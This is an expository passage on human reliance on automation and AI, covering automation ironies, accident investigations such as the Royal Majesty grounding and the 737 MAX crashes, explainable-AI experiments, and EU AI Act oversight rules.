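None of this helps if nobody is looking at the display, and Bainbridge expected operators not to watch one if the computer controlling the plant hardly ever failed. The machine has to alert the operator to rare failures that need a quick response. Vasta and Biondi favour sounds over visual alerts in cars, since a visual alert may draw the driver's eyes from the road. But alerts can be false alarms, and a machine can't alert anyone to a problem it doesn't detect. If a car fails to recognise a lorry as an obstacle, it may also fail to warn the driver about it.

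People tend to remember information better if they have had to think about what it means. Bainbridge therefore speculated that operators might react quickly with a display that makes everything obvious but learn little about the process from it, which would leave them worse off if the display failed. This suggests that transparency during routine work could weaken the understanding that operators need in an emergency.

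Operators need practice to regain lost skills. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so trainers also have to teach general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

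Practice can also matter to operators themselves. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. To the managers, this was disuse of the automation. But operators who keep their skills know they can take over if they have to. Without those skills, the job is boring but still carries great responsibility.

Some failures in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor can develop within seconds and without warning, so even a fully attentive operator could not work out what to do in time. Bainbridge thought that systems that can fail this quickly needed reliable automatic protection, and that engineers should not build them if they could not provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

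For slower failures, designers can change how people and machines share the work, so that operators stay involved before anything goes wrong. Adaptive automation does this by moving tasks between them as conditions change. Jessica Johnson pooled 35 studies that compared it with fixed automation or manual control. Workload fell by about 0.5 standard deviations, task performance improved by about 0.35, and measures of safety, such as how well people handled failures, improved by about 0.30. The confidence interval for safety runs from 0.05 to 0.55, so that benefit could be very small. Some studies compared adaptive automation with manual control, so the averages don't show how much better it is than fixed automation.

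The benefits of having a machine reallocate tasks depend on what triggers the change. Johnson found the smallest and least consistent benefits when the automation responded to a drop in the operator's performance. Operators could worry that the machine would take over whenever they made a small mistake. The benefits were largest when the automation responded to signs of the operator's state, such as high workload.

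Adaptive automation also needs to be transparent, because the operator might miss the change of mode each time tasks are reallocated. Johnson recommends showing the current mode, preferably with the reason for it, and letting people override it quickly. But it is uncertain whether sharing the work this way preserves the skills Bainbridge worried about. Only two of the 35 studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline, because the machine had handled the critical parts of the task.

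## What accidents show about missing understanding

In most monitoring experiments, researchers stage the failures and nobody gets hurt. Accident reports describe what happened to real crews, often minute by minute. The questions for each accident are what the operators did not know, whether they could have learned it from a display or training, and whether knowing it would have been enough.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

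The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), an autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the receiver's antenna cable came loose, and within another 20 minutes the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signals.

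The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate took no account of wind or current. Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour, which added up to 17 miles over more than 33 hours. (Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours.)

The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm. Its small screen then displayed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. Both were in much smaller characters than the position, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't used it. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the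 autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed it to read that mark, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on its track.

The autopilot checked the GPS position against one it calculated by dead reckoning, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were almost identical, so the alarm could not sound.

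On the second evening, the officers had several chances to notice the error.

| Time on 10 June | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | A radar target appears where the chief officer expects the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | He takes it for that buoy, although glare prevents him from seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, far to the west |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights that ships in the lanes can't normally see | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing |
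| About 21:45 | The second buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground near Nantucket Island | The master has the position checked and learns that the GPS is wrong by at least 15 miles |

Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

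The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen them before, so a lesson on dead reckoning would have added little. But they testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage. They did not know the receiver's current state, and a continuous alarm or a clear message on the console would probably have alerted them to it.

They probably also misunderstood the autopilot's alarm. During earlier GPS trouble, the position had jumped about and set off the alarm, so the officers had reason to expect a warning whenever the GPS was unreliable. The NTSB thought they likely didn't know about the alarm's limitation. This supports the view that operators should know how the mechanism works, because an officer who knew where the two positions came from could have worked out that the alarm's silence didn't prove the GPS was working.

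The failure to cross-check was a separate problem, because a cross-check would have exposed the error even if nobody knew about the change of mode. The ship had a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the GPS, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the true error by then was about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

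Other simple precautions would have worked. The officers had left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At the usual three metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The second officer had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, and he would have detected Nantucket at 12.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s with an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

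The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, was enough to trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

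On flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. None of these warnings referred to MCAS. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

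The crew had no way of knowing why the trouble had stopped, because Boeing had left MCAS out of both the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the MAX. Indonesia's investigators found that this "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems", according to their report as quoted in The Independent. A pilot who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted might have left them extended.

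On the previous flight, however, a different crew had landed the same aircraft safely despite the same fault. The captain noticed that the aircraft was automatically trimming nose-down and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. They followed the checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves when it shouldn't, which worked without any explanation of MCAS. Their success supports the view that operators need only the distinctions their task requires.

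Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian investigators still criticised the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals. The NTSB called that finding misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the second crash.

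The crew of flight 302 discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them after MCAS had acted twice. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric adjustments to the stabiliser by the pilots, which suggests they had reconnected its motor. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived. Knowing about the switches was not enough to save the crew, although it might have been if they had used the switches before the aircraft became so hard to hold.

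### What Boeing assumed

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow the runaway stabiliser checklist. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". When pilots tried out the failure in a simulator, Boeing's engineers produced it by moving the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor. These pilots therefore had only the stabiliser problem to identify, without the shaking column and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the airline crews faced at the same time.

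None of the three airline crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might produce when making assumptions about pilots' responses. It also wanted cockpit systems to direct pilots to the most urgent action, a more selective kind of transparency than displaying everything the automation is doing.

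### The accidents as a test of transparency

The accidents matter to the transparency debate partly because "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing-into" transparency, which lets operators observe what the automation is doing, from "seeing-through" transparency, in which the automation works so smoothly that operators don't notice it. Boeing chose the second kind for MCAS because the function was meant to make the MAX handle like the 737s pilots already knew.

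Boeing also had a commercial motive. Minutes of a company meeting record a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Skraaning and colleagues think that seeing-into transparency would have helped the pilots tremendously once the sensor failed.

They accept that some automation can stay hidden. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects skids and saves many lives, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. They also speculate that MCAS might have been safe in the background if it had required consistent readings from several sensors. On this account, designers can hide automation safely only if it doesn't need the operator's help when something goes wrong.

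This reading is sensible, but the accidents do little to test it, because no crew flew the same emergency with a visible MCAS. The pilots already had several warnings to deal with and might have missed another. A message identifying the faulty sensor could have helped more by explaining the other alerts. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee examined this failure in its report on the MAX.

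### A driver who had been warned

Missing information explains much less about a crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. The driver of a Tesla Model X was using Autopilot, the car's partly automated driving system. In its 2020 report, the NTSB found that the car steered out of its lane into the paved area between the motorway and an exit ramp. It sped up and hit the crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour, and the driver died. The car gave no collision warning, and neither the car nor the driver braked. The NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him.

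The owner's manual told drivers to stay attentive and warned that the car might not brake for stationary objects, particularly above 50 miles per hour. The driver also knew, and had told his family, that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. He had good reason to watch the road there, but he was looking at his phone and so could not act on what he knew.

The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations as well as to the driver's distraction and overreliance. It also criticised the car's reliance on detecting hands on the steering wheel to check that the driver was engaged. The car had detected none in the last six seconds before the crash. A system that monitored the driver's eyes might have detected the distraction earlier, and it would have worked even for drivers who had not read the manual.

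| Case | What the operators did not know | Could a display or training have told them? | Would knowing have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | That the GPS was using dead reckoning | Yes, a clear display or alarm | Probably, since they knew what the mode meant |
| Lion Air 610 | That MCAS existed, and when it operated | Yes, either | Possibly, but the previous crew managed without knowing |
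| Ethiopian 302 | Uncertain, since they apparently used the right switches | Operators had received the information, but the cockpit did not identify the fault | Only if they had acted on it early and left the switches off |
| Mountain View | Little about the danger itself | The manual and earlier trips already had | No, because he was not looking |

### Hindsight and unrecorded successes

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once you know how it turned out. The red lights seem an obvious warning to a reader who knows that the *Royal Majesty* was 17 miles off course. The second officer saw a detailed map that showed the ship on course, produced by equipment that had been reliable for years. He should still have checked, but the lights were less conspicuous to him than they are in a report about the grounding.

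A gap in a pilot's knowledge can seem to have caused an accident when it didn't. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, 16 of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottles when they described an aborted takeoff. If a pilot like these crashed for an unrelated reason, an investigator who tested the pilot would have a four-in-five chance of finding this gap. In three such accidents, the chance of finding it every time would be about one in two, although it had caused none of them. To show that a gap matters, investigators also need to know how common it is among crews who land safely.

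Investigators seldom learn how often operators cope without fully understanding the automation, because uneventful trips are rarely investigated. One Lion Air crew recovered, and investigators examined their flight because the same aircraft crashed on its next one. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had also coped with earlier GPS trouble by switching the autopilot to a different mode, a method they had found by trial and error. A fair assessment of what operators need to understand would include many more cases like these.

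Most accidents also have several causes. Indonesian investigators attributed the crash of flight 610 to design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance (Los Angeles Times, 2019), and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in their report. Better understanding may be one of several changes that would each have prevented an accident, but this doesn't make poor understanding the main cause or better understanding the best remedy.

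Investigators can disagree about the same recordings. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that, after the Ethiopian crash, US and French investigators accepted that the design of MCAS was a major cause but disputed how the Ethiopian report treated the crew's performance. The recorder could show when the pilots adjusted the stabiliser, but not what they expected it to do next.

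## Do explanations help people use AI predictions?

Engineers had written down the conditions under which MCAS acted, so investigators could look them up. A model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days contains no such list of conditions. Its developers collect past patients' records, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit what happened to those patients. A doctor sees the prediction for a new patient and decides whether to act on it, for instance by offering a place in a costly follow-up programme.

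Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, think that learned systems make the old problems of automation worse but don't change their structure. For example, a neural network that runs the heating makes it harder to know when the heater will come on, but people had that trouble with simpler controllers too.

That seems right for monitoring. For someone who has to accept or reject individual predictions, the main difference between an autopilot and a learned model is in their errors. When an autopilot does something its crew didn't expect, an engineer can usually find the rule responsible. A learned model's errors may have no description much shorter than a list of them, and retraining can remove some errors while creating new ones elsewhere.

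### Learning where an AI fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how well people learn where an AI goes wrong. They call the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They write this as a function *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), which is true when the AI's recommendation *h*(*x*) for a case *x* is correct and false otherwise. The user's mental model is a second function, *m*(*x′*), which is true for the cases in which the user trusts the AI. The prime shows that the user and the AI may have different information about a case. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed tablets, even though the hospital's records don't mention it.

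The experiments used a game in which players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI called Marvin made a recommendation. The player could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves. To score well, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

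If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, so it makes money only when *p* is above 80 per cent.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player learned about the blue ones too, but then accepted another small red circle by mistake. Only then did the player conclude that colour didn't matter. After about 45 rounds, the player made far fewer mistakes.

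Players scored better when Marvin's errors were simple to describe. They did worse if Marvin failed on both red squares and small circles than if it failed on red squares alone. They also did worse when each object had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. Players still learned when Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85 per cent of the error group and never wrong about other objects, though less easily than when it was wrong about the whole group. When it was wrong about 85 per cent of the error group and 15 per cent of the other objects, the share of players making the better choice stayed near half. Even a player who knew this pattern perfectly would have earned an average of only 1 cent, instead of 4, for each recommendation accepted outside the error group. One loss there cancelled four gains, so a player could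 easily have given up on a correct policy.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each condition and removed the worst-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn, which would make learning look easier than it was. The game was also easier than most real work, since every error pattern was a combination of features that players could see. A doctor reading X-rays has no short list of features to try. Even by 2026, little work had compared different patterns of AI errors, according to the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors*.

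### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

A user who has learned an AI's error boundary can lose the benefit when the developer updates the model. Bansal and colleagues summarise a separate 2019 paper in which they found that replacing an AI with a more accurate one could reduce how well the person and the AI performed together.

The payoffs of the assembly-line game show how. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, and that Marvin is wrong about all of those and right about the other 80. A player who knows this will compute the small circles, accept Marvin's answers for the rest and earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents. An update then makes Marvin right about 90 objects, including every small circle, but wrong about ten large squares it used to get right. The player still computes the small circles and accepts Marvin's answers for everything else.

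| | Marvin's accuracy | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 320 cents |
| After the update, with the old habits | 90% | 120 cents |
| After the update, once the player has learned the new errors | 90% | 360 cents |
| After an update that corrects ten small circles and adds no errors, with the old habits | 90% | 320 cents |

The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the first update scores 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent, and the second scores 100 per cent. Developers can train for compatibility by penalising new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system, although this may reduce accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) also argues for compatibility because users form their view of an AI's competence over many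 interactions.

Compatibility protects users even if they don't know about an update, but they can't benefit from the improvement until they hear about it or discover it themselves. In the last row of the table, the player still computes ten small circles that Marvin now gets right.

### Explaining each prediction

Learning from mistakes is slow, and dangerous in medicine, so researchers in explainable AI have looked for ways to give people the reasons for a model's predictions. Some explanations cover the whole model, while local explanations cover a single prediction, for example by highlighting the words in a review that most influenced the model.

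Early results looked good, because people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they made alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI would have done better still without the person. Some of their examples are:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
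| Predicting someone's income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Judging nutrition | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Predicting house prices | Wrong by $331,000 on average | Wrong by $200,000 | Wrong by $232,000 |

An explanation can produce improvements like these just by making people agree with the AI more often. Suppose the AI is right on 87 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an explanation raises agreement by ten percentage points whether the AI is right or wrong. People then gain 8.7 correct answers and lose 1.3, a net gain of 7.4, without getting better at spotting errors. If the AI were right only half the time, the same increase in agreement would not improve their accuracy.

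Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that always accepting its answer would not be the best policy. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, one kind of explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. A second also highlighted the words against it, in another colour. A third, adaptive kind did so only when the AI was unsure. For the logic questions, the explanations were written arguments.

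In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. But none of the explanations helped significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a four-point drop in people's accuracy when it is wrong cancels a one-point gain when it is right.

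A pilot study with 150 people and 50 beer reviews suggested that explanations did harm by leading people to stop reading too early. A reader who saw a highlighted first sentence full of praise, for example, might miss the complaint at the end. Also highlighting the words that pointed the other way reduced this effect, but people did no better overall than with the simpler highlights.

### When the whole model is visible

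*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model small enough to show in full on the screen, unlike the one behind the beer reviews. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

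The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and people saw either the amount it multiplied each feature by or only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. The researchers made sure the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same predictions for the flats, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation alone. After ten practice flats, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

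People who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing its predictions, so by one common test they understood it. But they did not follow it significantly more closely on ordinary flats, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it more closely would have helped.

The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct these predictions than people who couldn't. Suppose the model adds $300,000 for each bathroom. Someone can follow that calculation for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms and still not ask whether the third bathroom is worth that much.

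The researchers looked for the reason in later experiments. The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the whole United States, and the results were much the same. In the third, people estimated the price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared among people who were shown a note that the flat was unusual. This fits the explanation that people had been so busy with the model's details that they overlooked what was unusual about the flat. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight features and their weights did worst on several measures. This also fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned the analysis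 in advance.

### Persuasion, overload and the cost of checking

Overload can't be the only cause, because a few highlighted words in a beer review are easy to take in. People may also take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) mentions research in which explanations gave people a false sense of security. Dzindolet and her colleagues had similarly found, in the task with the camouflaged soldiers, that giving people a reason for the aid's errors made them rely on it more, even when the aid was poor.

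The explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 136 people, found that imperfect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. Highlights that seemed unrelated to what the model did also confused crowdworkers in the beer-review pilot.

Bansal and colleagues point out that checking an explanation can take as long as doing the task from scratch. Someone who can read a short review in 20 seconds saves no time if the highlights also take 20 seconds to assess properly, so they either ignore the highlights or accept them at a glance.

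Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments used the wrong kind. An explanation is useful if it makes the answer easy to verify. Suppose an AI reports that a contract lets the landlord raise the rent without notice, and cites clause 14. The tenant can read the clause to see whether the AI is right, without knowing how the AI works. The weights in the house-price model only let people check its arithmetic, which was correct even when the price was wrong.

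*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) supports this reply. It found that experts who saw only an AI's predictions performed worse than experts who also saw heatmaps, which are images coloured to mark the areas that most influenced each prediction. An inspector who sees a bright patch on a picture of a product can look for a scratch in that spot, and if there isn't one, the AI is probably wrong. Heatmaps presumably help less with a defect the AI has missed, because nothing directs the inspector to it.

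This also explains some of the results with uninhabited vehicles, where the fuller display let students compare the aid's figures with a map. But the students didn't reject more of the wrong advice, so making advice easier to check doesn't ensure that people will catch its errors.

### What the pooled results say

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on how well people and AI do together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do harm when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

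In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people working with a more accurate AI do worse than it would alone because they want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, underestimate the AI's accuracy, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. In one study it describes, experienced radiologists diagnosing lung cancer from scans were right about 60 per cent of the time, and the AI about 80 per cent. A radiologist who overrules such an AI without a specific reason to doubt it in that case will usually be wrong.

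Vaccaro and her colleagues covered experiments published up to the middle of 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Overruling a better AI does more harm on average. Its remaining errors may also be harder to find, since people have fewer of them to learn from.

A newer analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), isolates the effect of the explanations. It pooled 33 studies in which people chose between set answers.

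| Comparison | Improvement, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations is less than one extra right answer in 100. Most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the improvement from explanations fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant, so it is unclear from the better studies whether explanations add anything.

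The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Performance rose by 0.11 with explanations that identified influential features and by 0.07 with those that gave similar examples, and fell by 0.02 with those that described what would have changed the answer, but the differences between types could easily be due to chance. Haag thinks the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type. That is plausible, but the analysis could not test it.

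An average effect close to zero can also result from two large effects in opposite directions, as in the beer-review experiments. Haag measured only the share of correct answers, which could be the same whether nobody read the explanations or the explanations helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

### Explaining the weaknesses instead

An explanation of a single prediction gives reasons in support of it, but people deciding whether to accept the prediction may find it more useful to know where the AI tends to fail. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, this knowledge raised the share of correct decisions from 86 to 92 per cent.

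Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people who had to recognise fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. They gave people "behaviour descriptions", details of how the AI performs on particular groups of cases, for example that it often confuses two species of gull. These descriptions could make people working with the AI more accurate, both by helping them notice its failures and by leading them to rely on it more when it was more accurate than they were. Explanations of individual predictions had mostly achieved only the second.

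People can also use such knowledge to prevent failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of work in a US military research programme on explainable AI, describes a study in which researchers planted weaknesses in an AI that played a combat game. If there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, for example, the AI's troops stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. Participants who understood a weakness like this knew when to switch the AI off. They could also leave it on after using their own troops to lure enemies out of that corner.

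That review also suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may sometimes make a better partner than a more capable one, much as Lee and See had argued for automation in general. The combat game is a favourable test of this argument, because the researchers had built in the weaknesses themselves and so knew exactly what they were.

In most of these tasks, people judge one case at a time, and the case doesn't change while they decide. In a dynamic control task, they steer a process that keeps changing, which is closer to the work of a pilot or a plant operator. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that people supported by an AI did better at such a task when they had an explanation of the AI's weaknesses. So the benefit isn't limited to sorting pictures and reviews at their own pace.

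The method depends on somebody knowing the model's weaknesses. Developers can find many of them by testing the model separately on different groups of cases, but they have to think of the groups first. A list of weaknesses also goes out of date whenever an update changes which cases the model gets wrong.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires transparency and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems that select job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit. The Act set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products and 2 August 2026 for most of the other systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 August 2028 and 2 December 2027 respectively, at the latest.

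Article 13 requires the companies that develop the systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must include information that helps explain individual outputs only "where applicable".

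Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

| What the Act asks for | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Information about limits and about performance for particular groups | Well supported, if the information reaches the person making the decision |
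| Help with interpreting individual outputs | Small benefits on average, larger where it makes an answer easy to verify |
| Awareness of automation bias | Little support, since training and instructions have not prevented it |
| The power to overrule the system | Useful only to people who can tell when it is wrong |

The best-supported part of the Act is therefore the part least like an explanation of the AI's reasoning. But instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and a warning deep in a manual may never reach the recruiter looking at an applicant's score. The Act requires these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which may help.

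The instructions must also describe changes to the system that the provider planned from the start. The Act does not require an updated system to remain correct in the cases where users have learned to trust it.

Explanations have purposes other than improving decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. A rejected job applicant may need an explanation to challenge the decision, whether or not explanations help recruiters make fewer mistakes.

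Oversight, however, depends on catching mistakes, and the Act does not expressly require anyone to measure whether overseers do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) warns that bad predictions tend to make experts perform worse than they would without AI. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers at the university want organisations to test the AI and its users together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly. A hospital that tested its doctors only with an accurate AI would learn how often they accept good advice, but not how they respond to bad advice.

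## Can people learn what to expect from generative AI and agents?

An X-ray classifier does one kind of task, so a doctor who works with it for long enough may learn which cases it gets wrong. Generative AI produces text, code or images in response to whatever a person types. A user who knows how well a chatbot drafted a tenancy agreement has little basis for predicting how well it will check a child's homework. Heymann and Degani's procedure requires listing a system's tasks in advance, which nobody can do for generative AI.

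### Why expectations are hard to form

People usually assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones. Someone who can solve a differential equation can presumably add up a bill. This reasoning often fails with AI, because a system can do well on tasks that people find hard and still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that could summarise vast amounts of text but miscounted the letters in common words.

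The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that people may treat fluent or confident output as evidence that it is correct, and that AI systems have no reputation or professional role to help people interpret a mistake. A client who has used the same accountant for ten years can tell a slip from incompetence, but it is harder to know what one strange answer from a chatbot means. The same question may also get a different answer tomorrow, by chance or because the developer has changed the model.

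AI agents add another difficulty because they carry out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, editing files and running programs, while the user typically just sets the goal and looks at the result. If an agent takes 50 actions and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. To find it, the user would have to check all 50, and most people use an agent to avoid that work.

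### Inferring one ability from another

Nobody can test a model on every question, so people try a few and generalise. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect* (2024) represents this with a "human generalization function", *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), which is a person's belief, after seeing the model *f* respond to question *x′*, that it will answer another question, *x*, correctly. A model suits its users if they can tell from a few answers which other questions to give it.

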